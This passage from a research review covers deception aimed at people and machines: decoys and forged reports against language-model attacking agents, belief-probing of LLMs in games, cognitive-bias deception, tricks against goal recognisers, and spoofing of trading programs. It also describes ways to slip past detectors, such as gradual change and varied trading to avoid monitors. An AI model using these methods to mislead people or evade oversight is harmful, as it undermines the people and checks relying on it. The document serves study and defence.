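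A defender can cause that second error deliberately. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) described 773 attacks by seven models in a controlled cloud environment that contained real weaknesses. One of its nine techniques was a forged security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. For GPT-5.6 Cyber and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families, this report alone cut successful attacks from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed it and stopped early. This is dissimulation, because the report hid the real targets by making them look false. It exploited the same caution that protects an agent from decoys.

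With all nine techniques in place, successful attacks by the seven models fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. The ordinary condition already included standard canaries, so the drop came from the additional deception. Unlike Ghifiardi's experiment, this one left the underlying weaknesses open, and deception did prevent attacks. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result and ran only about ten attacks per model under each condition, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance.

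Against the strongest model tested, OpenAI's Astra, decoys mainly gave the defender more time. Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 attacks, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus, 2 of 10 for GLM 5.3 and none for the other four models. With deception in place, Astra's average attack took 81 minutes instead of 9, and it completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4.

Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive, while *Hacking the Hackers* concluded that they were no more resistant. The per-model figures behind the second claim are less clear-cut, because newer versions of both Claude Opus and GPT took less of the bait. Claude Opus took 92% in version 4.6, 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, while GPT-5.4 took 82% and GPT-5.5 took 72%. Comparisons across the two families hide this trend. Results from any one generation of models are likely to become outdated quickly.

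### Failures of inference and failures of action

An agent that acts on a deception may have misjudged its adversary, or it may have judged the adversary correctly but failed to use that judgement. Experiments that measure the agent's beliefs during play can distinguish these two cases.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports results from more than 8,700 games of a version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members and then try to talk their way out of suspicion. The 21 models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. At fixed points in each discussion, players reported whom they suspected and how strongly. Their answers were well calibrated, meaning that suspicions held with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Larger models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. When models played against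 copies of themselves, every model had a negative deception score. The models may therefore have detected impostors well partly because the impostors deceived poorly, and the results do not show how they would fare against a skilled deceiver.

Mirakhor's players debated in set stages, and removing that structure lowered the crew's accuracy in voting out impostors by 21.6 percentage points.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two actions, an enlarged version of a simple poker game, and a party game in which one player must bluff about a secret word. They trained a simple linear formula to predict each hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the model's internal activations just before it acted. They also asked the model directly. In four of five comparisons, the formula's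 predictions were more accurate than the model's answers. A model's account of an adversary's behavior can therefore leave out information present in its activations.

Those internal beliefs had weaknesses that a deceiver might exploit. They were fairly accurate when the model could identify the opponent's type in a single step of reasoning, but much less accurate when it had to combine several steps. In the repeated games, early updates were about the size that Bayes' rule requires, while later ones were too small. The opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from the activations. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could cooperate at the start, defect in the middle and cooperate again near the end. They did not test this. The opponents in their repeated games followed fixed strategies and were not trying to deceive.

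The larger failure was in turning beliefs into actions. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best response to its internal belief. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models also favoured whichever action was labelled "A", which an opponent could exploit without changing the models' beliefs.

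Writing the belief into the prompt changed what the models did but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The format may be part of the problem, because the standard prompt allowed only a single-letter answer with no written reasoning. The gap was also smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, where it mostly disappeared in two-action games but returned in three-action games.

Because an agent's beliefs are only weakly linked to its actions, planting a false belief may not produce the action a deceiver wants, and giving the agent the truth may not prevent a mistake. A designer could let a separate program choose the best response to the model's belief, which would have raised payoffs in Sobotka and colleagues' games. But if a deceiver had given the model a false belief, the program would also act on that belief more reliably.

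## Which deceptions depend on human cognitive limits

Military deception developed to fool people, and much of the traditional advice is about exploiting weaknesses in human perception, memory and judgement. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, matched weaknesses that psychologists had measured in the laboratory to methods of deception. He offered few historical examples, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular mistake. A program may share one of these human weaknesses, have a different feature that a deceiver can exploit in the same way, or have neither.

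### Reinforcing what the observer believes

Heuer's main conclusion was that strengthening a target's existing belief is far easier than changing it. US military doctrine calls this Magruder's principle. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, and they explain away what does not fit. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, so that the Germans would trust its other double agents more. The Germans kept believing the agent was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

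Heuer also cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases involved exploiting the target's preconceptions. There were warnings in every case. These figures probably overstate how well deception works, because historians are more likely to record a famous success than a trick nobody noticed. They also do not show how often deception succeeded without exploiting preconceptions.

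One cause of the problem is anchoring, in which people start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little. Another is that analysts often receive evidence in small pieces. A US review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the evidence as a whole.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10%. On each of the next five days, the analyst receives an independent report that is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. Together, the reports raise the probability to 96%. An analyst who weighs each report separately against the original 10% never gets above 25%.

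A program that applies Bayes' rule and keeps a running total reaches 96%, and Heuer suggested Bayesian methods as a way to avoid anchoring. But the result also depends on the program's prior. If the prior is 0.1% instead of 10%, the same five reports raise the probability to only 20%, so a deceiver can benefit from a program's prior as well as from a person's preconceptions. The program still gives contrary evidence its full weight, however. Two more reports would raise the probability to 69%, while a person who had explained away the first five might explain away those as well.

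The order of the evidence also matters to people. Heuer advised deceivers who need to change a target's mind to start with strong, obvious evidence and quickly follow it with more. If the dramatic evidence comes last, the target may already have forgotten or misread the earlier evidence. Order makes no difference to a program that multiplies independent likelihoods. It may matter to language models, since those that Sobotka and colleagues tested did not update enough late in a game, much as people resist revising a first impression.

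People also hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence was false. In an experiment Heuer describes, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and the experimenters gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were fake, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. A double agent's reports may therefore keep influencing an intelligence service after it has caught the agent. A program that stores each report with its source can delete the agent's reports and recalculate. Removing the reports' effect from a neural network trained on them is much harder, because that effect is spread across the network's weights.

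### Repetition and gradual change

Heuer pointed out that people whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate its likelihood, which makes them hard to lull. A deceiver can wear them down by provoking several false alarms. This works partly because people, unlike programs, get tired and bored, but also because it is reasonable to trust an alarm less after it has been wrong many times.

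A simple formula estimates the chance that an alarm means an attack by adding one to the number of past attacks, adding two to the number of past alarms, and dividing the first sum by the second. With no history, it gives 50%. After 23 false alarms, as in the Egyptian case, it gives 1/25, or 4%. A program using this formula would discount new alarms as much as a complacent person would, even though it doesn't tire. An operator who raises the program's alarm threshold after every false alarm produces the same effect.

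Magicians use repetition to create an expectation. In the vanishing ball trick, which Masters and colleagues describe, the magician throws a ball into the air twice and then only pretends to throw it. Most spectators report seeing the ball leave the magician's hand the third time. A camera would not record the ball leaving the hand that time, but a tracking program that fills gaps with predicted motion could make a similar mistake.

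The CIA's deception maxims, compiled around 1980, include the related observation that people often fail to notice a change that happens in small steps. This weakness depends on what the observer uses for comparison, and a program can easily share it. If a detector raises an alarm only when activity grows by more than 10% in a day, an adversary can increase its activity by 5% a day and more than quadruple it in a month. A detector that compares each day with a fixed baseline would catch this, but it would also react to harmless long-term changes.

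### Small samples, doubtful reports and missing evidence

People have more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount with some contradictions. Heuer therefore supported the traditional advice that deceivers should control as many of the target's sources as possible, to keep credible contradictions from reaching the target.

Programs can make the same error if they treat observed frequencies as true ones. Suppose an adversary attacks three times, always from the north. A program that uses the raw frequency will predict that every attack will come from the north, but a standard 95% confidence bound allows the true rate to be as low as 37%. Li and Huang's poker program avoids this error by assuming the smallest weakness consistent with its data. A large sample can also mislead if it leaves out the situations that matter, as happened with the millions of positions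 from KataGo's games against itself.

People tend to either trust a source or reject it, then treat any report they accept as certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports that are each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is only 51%. A program makes the same mistake when its image classifier passes the planner a label, such as "tank", without its probability.

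People also find it hard to notice what is missing. In an experiment Heuer cites, some people were given an incomplete diagram of everything that could go wrong in a system. They failed to recognise the gaps, even though the missing items should have been obvious. Heuer concluded that leaving something out is less dangerous for a deceiver than showing something wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a camp is equally likely to hold a real unit or a dummy. A real unit produces visible supply traffic 90% of the time, while the deceiver can fake it for only 10% of dummies. If the observer sees no traffic, the chance that the unit is real falls to 10%. A program that updates only when something happens will leave it at 50%. Programs can avoid this error more easily than people, because a designer can make the program check for each expected sign, though the designer still has to think of the signs to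 include.

### Attention, memory and stage magic

In a card trick described by Masters and colleagues, a magician shows a spectator five cards and asks them to memorise one. The magician puts one card in a pocket and shows the other four, and the spectator's card is gone. The trick works because the spectator concentrated on one card and does not remember the others well enough to notice that they have changed too.

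Masters and colleagues built a goal recogniser that makes mistakes of this kind, so that a deceiver can predict what a human observer will believe. When several events happen at once, the recogniser stores only one. It gives each event a magnitude, meaning how noticeable it is, and a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance}(o) = \max_g \frac{\text{cheapest cost of reaching } g}{\text{cheapest cost of reaching } g \text{ via the remembered events and } o}$$

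An event that fits an efficient plan for some goal has a relevance of 1. The recogniser multiplies each event's relevance by its share of the total magnitude and stores the event with the highest result. In one example, a deceiver takes an indirect route to its real goal while staging other events along an efficient route to a false one. Its real movements have relevances of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58 at three successive steps, while the staged events always have a relevance of 1. Even if the real and staged events are equally noticeable, the recogniser stores only the staged ones and ends up assigning the false goal a probability of almost 99%.

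At each step, the recogniser then multiplies the magnitudes of the stored events by a decay factor and deletes any events that fall below a threshold. With a factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, an event of magnitude 1 disappears after four steps and one of magnitude 8 after seven. If the record of where the agent started is deleted, the recogniser measures the agent's efficiency from the wrong place. In a later version of the model, irrelevant events decay faster, just as a magician's audience soon forgets a prop that seems to have served its purpose.

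The last part of the model is confirmation bias. The recogniser's confidence depends on whether the latest move was towards the goal it already favoured:

$$\beta = e^{a-b-c}$$

Here $a$ is the distance to that goal before the move, $b$ is the distance after it, and $c$ is the length of the move. A one-unit move straight towards the goal gives a confidence of 1, and a one-unit move directly away gives 0.14. The recogniser also uses its previous probabilities as the priors for each new estimate. In a test with a zigzag path to one of three goals, a standard recogniser assigned the real goal a probability of 49% when the agent arrived, while the extended one still assigned 96% to a false goal.

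This stubbornness arises because the model counts early evidence repeatedly, which Bayes' rule does not require. At each step, the model scores all the events in its memory and then multiplies by probabilities that already include most of them. Suppose the evidence so far favours a decoy by 2 to 1 after one step, 4 to 1 after two, 2 to 1 after three and not at all after four. The correct probability of the decoy is then 50%, but multiplying the four ratios gives 16 to 1, or 94%. A correctly programmed recogniser would not have this flaw, but a designer who misunderstood how to update priors could introduce it.

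The model reproduces some known human errors. In an earlier experiment that Masters and colleagues cite, people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to a goal too soon, and stuck with it after the evidence turned against it. However, the researchers did not fit the model to human data. They later illustrated it with a board game in which one player secretly connects two points. After two turns, a standard recogniser gave the real connection the highest probability, 21%, while the extended recogniser gave it 16% and a false connection 30%. No formal experiment compared these calculated probabilities with what people believed.

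A program that can process and store everything its sensors detect is immune to distraction and forgetting of this kind, but many real systems have limits. A camera may zoom in on only one place at a time, a radar may follow a limited number of objects, and a language model has a limited context. A deceiver who knows how such a system selects what to examine or discard could use a noisy event much as a magician does. The event has to score highly under the system's selection rule, and it may look unremarkable to a person.

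### Haste and sunk costs

Heuer observed that policymakers most want an analysis within two or three days of an event, before much evidence has arrived. The analyst has to rely on preconceptions, and the early judgement then shapes how they see later evidence. Once that judgement is in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have an interest in defending it.

A program with a deadline has a similar weakness, since it may have to act before its search is complete. But it can discard its first answer afterwards. Heuer suggested that people could try to rethink a problem from scratch, but admitted that no experiment had shown this to be possible. A program can do it by clearing its memory and running again. Some planners save time by repairing an existing plan instead, and a deceiver could exploit this by causing the first plan to be bad.

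Sunk costs are past losses that should not affect a decision but often do. A commander who has moved reserves north with great effort may be reluctant to admit the mistake and bring them back. A standard planner weighs only future losses and gains. If moving the reserves back loses 3 points and protects something worth 5, the planner moves them, whatever was lost in the first move. A deceiver can still benefit from the 3 points or the hours lost in the return, so luring a machine into a commitment that is hard to reverse works even if the machine has no sunk-cost bias.

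How language-model agents behave is less clear, because they learn from human writing and do not necessarily compare costs explicitly. OpenAI's Astra spent much longer on its attacks when Tracebit used deception against it, but the delay alone does not show that past effort influenced its decisions.

### Deceptive movement tested on people

The methods for planning deceptive routes assume that an observer expects efficient movement. People share this expectation, and psychologists have studied it in infants as young as 12 months. This suggests that a route designed to fool a recogniser may also fool a person, at least for part of the way.

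Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested this. Their observer model gives each goal $G$ a probability of approximately

$$P(G \mid s_1, s_T) \propto P(G)\, e^{V_G(s_T) - V_G(s_1)}$$

where $s_1$ is the starting position, $s_T$ is the current position, and $V_G$ measures how favourable a position is for reaching $G$. A parameter sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. If the observer expects none, a small departure from the shortest route to the real goal is misleading. If it expects some, the deceiver has to go closer to the decoy. If it expects almost random movement, no route can mislead it, and the deceiver might as well take the shortest one.

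The planner finds the route that makes a decoy appear most likely relative to the real goal, while reaching the real goal with the highest possible probability. If several routes are equally deceptive, it picks the fastest. Savas and colleagues tested only these exaggerated routes on people, because research on robot motion by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had found them more deceptive than ambiguous ones.

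The first study recruited 320 people online. Each saw part of one route through a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals, guessed the destination and rated their confidence. There were four kinds of route, cut off at 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their length, and 20 people saw each combination. The new method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' method. Both the new method and the strategy of going to the decoy first misled people up to the halfway point. The published test statistics fit a comparison of three methods among 240 people better than a comparison of four among 320, so they may contain an error or leave out one of the methods.

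The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The decoy-first strategy did badly, but this was not a fair test of visiting a decoy, because the strategy chose the decoy closest to the real goal, and the route to it was the same as the shortest route to the real goal. The new method produced about as many wrong first guesses as Dragan and colleagues' method. When Savas and colleagues counted second guesses too, the new method was clearly better, because people misled by the older method often named the real goal second. A decoy near the real goal may therefore be enough if the observer can guard only one place, but not if they can guard two.

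These experiments are good evidence that simulated movement deceives people as well as recognisers. However, participants saw a single route on a simple map, had nothing at stake and had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

### Suspicion and human attackers

Expecting deception does not reliably protect people. A magician's audience knows a trick is coming, and Heuer noted that magicians use this alertness to control where people look. A suspicious analyst must decide which evidence to reject, and will probably reject whatever contradicts their preconceptions. If the deceiver is reinforcing those preconceptions, the analyst throws out the true evidence.

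Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The plans were genuine in five cases and fabricated in the other five. The enemy believed all five fabrications and rejected four of the five genuine plans, so it was right only once. Tossing a coin would have given about five correct answers. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how damaging misplaced suspicion can be. Tracebit's forged security report exploited a similar error in language-model agents.

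*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, examined suspicion in 132 professional red teamers, who test organisations' security by attacking their networks. Each worked alone for two days on a simulated network of 50 real computers. In some conditions, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked like ordinary machines but rejected every login attempt. On the first day, the researchers split participants into four groups by whether the network had decoys and whether participants were warned about possible deception. On the second day, all participants attacked a new version of the network without a warning, and only the group that had started with neither decoys nor a warning faced decoys.

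At the end of the first day, participants described whether they thought the network was deceiving them, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. It was 3.21 with the warning and 2.58 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the statistics, the comparison covered only about 65 people. Suspicion was highest among those who had both the decoys and the warning.

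Among participants who faced decoys without a warning, those who suspected less deception reported more self-doubt (a correlation of −0.54). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants may have blamed their own ability for failures the decoys caused. Among participants who had both decoys and a warning, those who suspected more deception reported more confidence. These are correlations between participants' answers after the event, so they are weak evidence about cause. A later analysis of how the participants attacked found that decoys had the greatest effect when combined with a warning, which contradicts the common view that decoys work only if attackers don't know about them.

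In Moonraker, a related experiment, deception on the attacked computers stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has since funded ReSCIND, a programme to develop defences that exploit attackers' cognitive biases. Such defences may not work against language-model attackers, since the decoys in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire distracted human testers from real weaknesses but did not distract the models. A login that always fails also wastes a program's time, but without causing the self-doubt it causes in a person.

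### Deceptions that people see through

Some deceptions work better on machines than on people. Walking past a decoy goal reveals the deception to a person, but the cost-based recogniser that Masters and Sardina studied does not detect it because it ignores the route.

In the earlier open-ground example, the decoy is 14 units from the start, the real goal is 10 units from the start, and the two goals are 8 units apart. A recogniser with equal priors, whose probabilities fall exponentially with cost ($\beta = 0.1$), still gives the decoy a probability of 73% when the traveller is one unit past it. Adding the rule that a traveller bound for the decoy would stop there 99% of the time lowers that probability to 2.6%. The recogniser lacked a simple piece of knowledge that any person would have and that a programmer can supply.

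Savas and colleagues' observer model has the same limitation because it ignores the route between the start and the current position. In their first study, the decoy-first route stopped misleading people after the halfway point. This fits the idea that people recognise a decoy once the traveller has left it, but the experiment did not test that directly.

The same limitation protects the recogniser from confirmation bias. Its ranking does not depend on earlier positions, so its first guess cannot influence later ones. Adding a memory would help it detect when a deceiver has passed a decoy, but would also give the deceiver a history to manipulate.

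Rules that save computing time create another weakness. Masters and colleagues describe a recogniser that permanently removes a goal from its list if the agent turns sharply away from it. A deceiver could make one such turn near the start and then head for the removed goal. People also dismiss possibilities too early, but they can change their minds when the agent turns back. A deceiver could also exploit the preference for options labelled "A" that Sobotka and colleagues found in language models, or the blind spot that let a weak program beat KataGo.

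### Which methods work on whom

In the table, "strong" evidence means controlled experiments or a proof about a specified program. "Moderate" evidence tests the method less directly, and "weak" evidence consists of plausible reasoning, a few cases, or correlations.

| Works on | Method | What it exploits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Dulling alertness through boredom | Fatigue and wandering attention | Moderate |
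| People only | Making attackers doubt their own ability | Self-doubt | Weak |
| Mainly people | Using reports from a source the target later discredits | Impressions that outlast their evidence | Strong for people, weak for trained networks |
| Mainly people | Encouraging the target to stick with a costly mistake | Sunk costs and commitment | Weak for people, unknown for language models |
| Both | Reinforcing an existing belief | Expectations in people, priors in programs | Strong |
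| Both | Repeated false alarms | Learning from past cases | Moderate for people, strong for programs that re-estimate rates |
| Both | Changing behaviour in small steps | Comparison with the recent past | Weak for people, strong for detectors that compare one day with the next |
| Both | Showing a few consistent signs | Overconfidence in small samples | Strong for people, moderate for programs |
| Both | Omitting signs that a real force would give | Failure to notice missing evidence | Moderate for people, weak for programs |
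| Both | Distraction and overload | Limited attention and memory, or limited sensors and storage | Strong for people, weak for programs |
| Both | Forcing an early decision | Deadlines | Moderate for people, weak for programs |
| Both | Moving towards a decoy | Expectation of efficient movement | Strong |
| Both | Making real targets or plans look fake | Misplaced suspicion | Weak for people, strong for some language-model agents |
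| Machines only | Continuing past a decoy | Recognisers that ignore the route | Strong for the recogniser, moderate for people's immunity |
| Machines only | Turning sharply away from the real goal once | Permanent removal of goals | Weak |
| Machines only | Creating positions that training rarely covered | Gaps in a program's experience | Strong for KataGo, though the error concerned a threat and not intent |
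| Machines only | Changing the order or labels of options | Preference for a particular label | Moderate for the preference, weak as a method of deception |

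## Evidence from financial markets: orders placed to mislead trading programs

Outside the laboratory, traders have deceived trading programs to make money by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that others infer demand or supply that does not exist. The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act.

### The order book

A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the exchange's order book, a list of outstanding orders to buy (bids) and to sell (offers). The highest bid and the lowest offer are called the best quotes. Wang, Hoang and colleagues explain in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2021) that honest orders reflect what traders know about a security's value, so a program that learns from the book can make better decisions than one that ignores it.

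One simple signal is the imbalance between the quantity bid, $B$, and the quantity offered, $A$:

$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}$$

With 500 units bid and 500 offered, the imbalance is 0. A spoofer who wants to sell 500 units adds a false bid for 4,000, which raises the imbalance to $(4500 - 500)/5000 = 0.8$. Programs that treat this as a sign of buying intent predict that the price will rise, so they bid higher. If they bid 2 cents more per unit, the spoofer sells them its 500 units for an extra $10 and cancels the false bid. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places false offers to lower the price.

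As with a feint, the program's data are accurate. The bid for 4,000 is real, and until it is withdrawn, anyone can sell to the spoofer at its price. Spoofers therefore usually place misleading orders just behind the best quote, where other traders' orders will be filled first, and withdraw them before the price reaches that level.

Cancelling an order is poor evidence of deception. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the NASDAQ exchange in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders, half of them in less than a second. Suppose 1% of large orders are false and spoofers cancel all of these, while honest traders cancel 95% of theirs. A cancellation then raises the probability that an order was false from 1% to only 1.05%.

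### Intent in court

Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so prosecutors have to prove what a trader intended when placing an order. In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the commodities trader Michael Coscia in the first federal prosecution for spoofing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the markets included gold, soybean meal and soybean oil. Coscia had commissioned a program that placed small and large orders simultaneously on opposite sides of the market. According to Judge Ripple (2017) in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the government argued that the large orders created an illusion of supply and demand.

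Prosecutors said the program kept the large orders open for only hundreds of milliseconds and cancelled them at once if anyone filled even part of one. The defence replied that large orders were lawful, that anyone could have traded with Coscia's, and that he had executed them more than 8,000 times (Chicago Sun-Times, 2015). His lawyer also said that he filled large orders more often than other high-frequency traders did. The figure of 8,000 means little without knowing how many orders he placed. The instruction to cancel after a partial fill is better evidence of intent, although an honest trader might also cancel if a fill suggested that the price was about to move.

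Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. The program used by Navinder Sarao, a British trader, could automatically move his orders to the back of this queue, which made them less likely to trade but left the displayed quantity unchanged. This feature is harder to explain innocently. Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* also lists a "cancel if close" function, very low execution rates for his large orders, and emails that a judge in his extradition case called direct evidence of dishonesty.

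Sarao admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014 he used an automated program to manipulate the market for E-minis, futures contracts based on the S&P 500 share index. Prosecutors said his large sell orders pushed prices down, and he then cancelled the orders and bought contracts. When he pleaded guilty in 2016, he agreed to pay the $12.9 million he had earned (Fortune, 2016).

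Sarao's part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by more than 1,000 points, is much less certain. Before the crash, he allegedly placed orders worth about $200 million and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Authorities said these orders added to the market's volatility and that other trading algorithms made it worse by responding rapidly. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had initially blamed a mutual fund's large sell order, an explanation that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed, according to Fortune (2016). Wang and colleagues note that later analysis has cast doubt on Sarao's causal role. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a spoofer can crash a market, though it is strong evidence of deliberate, profitable spoofing.

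### Thinly traded securities

Recent cases involve much less active markets. Chmiel (2025) reported in *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties* that Ryan Cole agreed in August 2025 to pay more than $357,000 to settle SEC charges that he used fake orders to manipulate prices of thinly traded options. In June 2026, the California day trader Mingran Wang pleaded guilty over a scheme that, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and brought in about $1.3 million. He targeted more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, which are US-traded securities representing shares in foreign companies.

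The SEC's complaint (2026) reconstructs one episode in January 2023 second by second. Mingran Wang offered 100 shares of Mabuchi Motor at $7.33, just below the best offer of $7.38, and cancelled four seconds later. He repeated this at successively lower prices. Within half a minute, the best offer had fallen to $7.04 and the midpoint between the best bid and offer to $6.86. He left a final false offer open at $7.05 while he bought 4,400 shares near the midpoint through another broker. The next morning he reversed the process with false bids and sold all the shares for between $7.15 and $7.205.

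The trader made about $1,270. If the best bid didn't change while he lowered the offers, the midpoint was about $7.03 before he began. Buying at that price and selling at the next morning's initial midpoint of $7.075 would have earned him only about $200. His trades made up all the volume in this security on both days, whereas in a busy market an order for 100 shares would have had little effect.

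He also tried to mislead anyone monitoring his trading. His notes recommended varying the size and timing of trades, switching between securities, trading less often and accepting some losses. Spoofers who follow such advice well may never appear in court records, so the known cases give no reliable estimate of how common spoofing is or how often it succeeds. They probably overrepresent careless or unusually active spoofers.

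### Programs, people or both

Unlike laboratory experiments, court cases can provide evidence of deception in working markets, for real money, by people whose intent the authorities had to prove. The cases seldom establish whether a program or a person was deceived. Both trade on the same exchanges, and a person may have set the limits within which a program traded.

The timing of the orders gives some evidence of whether they misled people or programs. People commonly need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so few could have noticed one of Coscia's large orders, decided what it meant and traded before it disappeared. His victims were therefore probably mostly programs. Mingran Wang's last false offer stayed open for 40 minutes, long enough to mislead people too. But a few seconds before he placed it, the best offer was $7.04, a price he had not quoted, so another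 seller had probably followed his offers down within seconds. That speed suggests a program but does not prove it.

### Records from exchanges

Complete exchange records include spoofers whom the authorities never caught. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used every order and trade on the Korea Exchange during their study period. The data identified individual accounts, so they could link a false order to the same investor's other trades, which is not possible with the public order book. They found investors placing orders that were unlikely to be filled but made the book look heavily unbalanced.

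These false orders were placed far from the current price. They worked because of how the exchange disclosed orders at the time. If an exchange publishes only the total quantity on each side, for example, a bid for 4,000 units far below the market adds as much to the total as one next to the best bid, with almost no risk of being filled. A trading program can't give distant orders less weight without knowing their prices. The targets were usually companies with volatile share prices, low market value and less transparent management.

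Lee and colleagues used fixed thresholds to identify spoofing from the characteristics of orders and the sequence of each investor's actions. Their data are therefore not biased towards prosecuted cases, but the results depend on their choice of thresholds, and no court tested each investor's intent. Another researcher named Wang (2015) studied index futures in Taiwan and, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), found spoofing to be profitable, destabilising and more likely in busy periods.

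The 2025 paper uses neural networks to estimate how vulnerable an order book is to spoofing. It criticises an earlier detection method for assuming that spoofers place their orders optimally and that past orders do not affect how prices move. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) addresses spoofing spread across several price levels. In the earlier example, eight false bids for 500 units each would raise the total imbalance to the same 0.8 as one bid for 4,000, but a detector that looks for a single huge order would miss them.

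### Simulated markets

Exchange records cannot show what prices would have been without the false orders. Wang and colleagues could measure this by running the same simulated market with and without a spoofer, keeping the traders' arrival times, private valuations and information identical. Each market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one security. Some traders ignored the order book, while others used it to estimate the probability that a bid at price $P$ would trade:

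$$f(P) = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}$$

Successes are recent bids at $P$ or lower that traded, plus offers to sell at $P$ or lower. Failures are recent bids at $P$ or higher that did not trade. A trader who values a unit at $v$ then chooses the bid with the largest expected gain, $(v - P)\,f(P)$.

Suppose $v$ is $100. At $96 the trader counts 8 successes and 2 failures, for an expected gain of $4 \times 0.8 = 3.20$. At $98 it counts 19 successes and 1 failure, for an expected gain of $2 \times 0.95 = 1.90$, so it bids $96. If a spoofer's unfilled bids add 10 failures at $96, the expected gain there drops to $4 \times 0.4 = 1.60$, and the trader bids $98 instead. Sellers who learn from the order book also ask for more, because high bids raise their estimate of the chance that a high offer will find a buyer.

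Wang and colleagues first looked for equilibria without a spoofer, in which no trader could gain by switching to another of the 11 available strategies. In 16 of 18 market settings, at least some traders learned from the order book. Learning helped traders most when there were many of them, the underlying value was stable and their private information was poor. It also generally increased traders' total gains and made prices track the underlying value more closely.

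The spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid. The order books averaged 12 units on each side in the smaller markets and 30 in the larger ones. Prices rose in every setting where traders learned from the order book.

| Average effect of spoofing | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Total gains of traders who learned from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Total gains of traders who ignored it | +19 | +40 |
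| Greatest possible gains from trade, for comparison | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The learners' losses were at most about 1% of the possible gains from trade. In the smaller markets, a spoofer that bought one unit, placed false bids to push up the price and then resold the unit made 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 when it bought and resold without false bids. The advantage from spoofing was consistent but small, at least when the spoofer resold only one unit.

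Spoofing raised prices more in the smaller markets, which fits the recent prosecutions, where the securities were thinly traded. The effect also tended to grow over time where most traders were learners, because each learner's higher bids seemed to confirm the others' false belief. Where most traders ignored the order book, they partly corrected the price.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,160 days of a market with 1,000 ordinary traders and 10 high-frequency programs that predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing also hurt these programs, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. One likely reason is that an imbalance can never exceed 1. In the worked example, doubling the false bid to 8,000 raises the imbalance only from 0.8 to 0.89.

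These simulations isolate cause and effect, but they rely on simple trading rules. The spoofer in Wang and colleagues' model could also react instantly to any market change, so its false bids never traded, whereas real spoofers risk having theirs filled.

### Reducing the damage

A trader who ignores the order book cannot be misled by it, but gives up all the information in honest orders. A defender who plays safe against feigned preferences makes a similar trade-off. When Wang and colleagues let traders change strategies in response to the spoofer, fewer traders learned from the book, but in most settings some still did.

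Traders did better by ignoring only part of the order book. The best quotes were the most informative, and skipping a single price level behind them did learners little harm. Skipping the level with the false bids largely protected learners, and false bids placed further from the best quote were less effective. Once traders could choose which level to skip, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains. But Wang and colleagues tested only a few ways of placing false bids, and spoofing at several levels at once may be harder to avoid.

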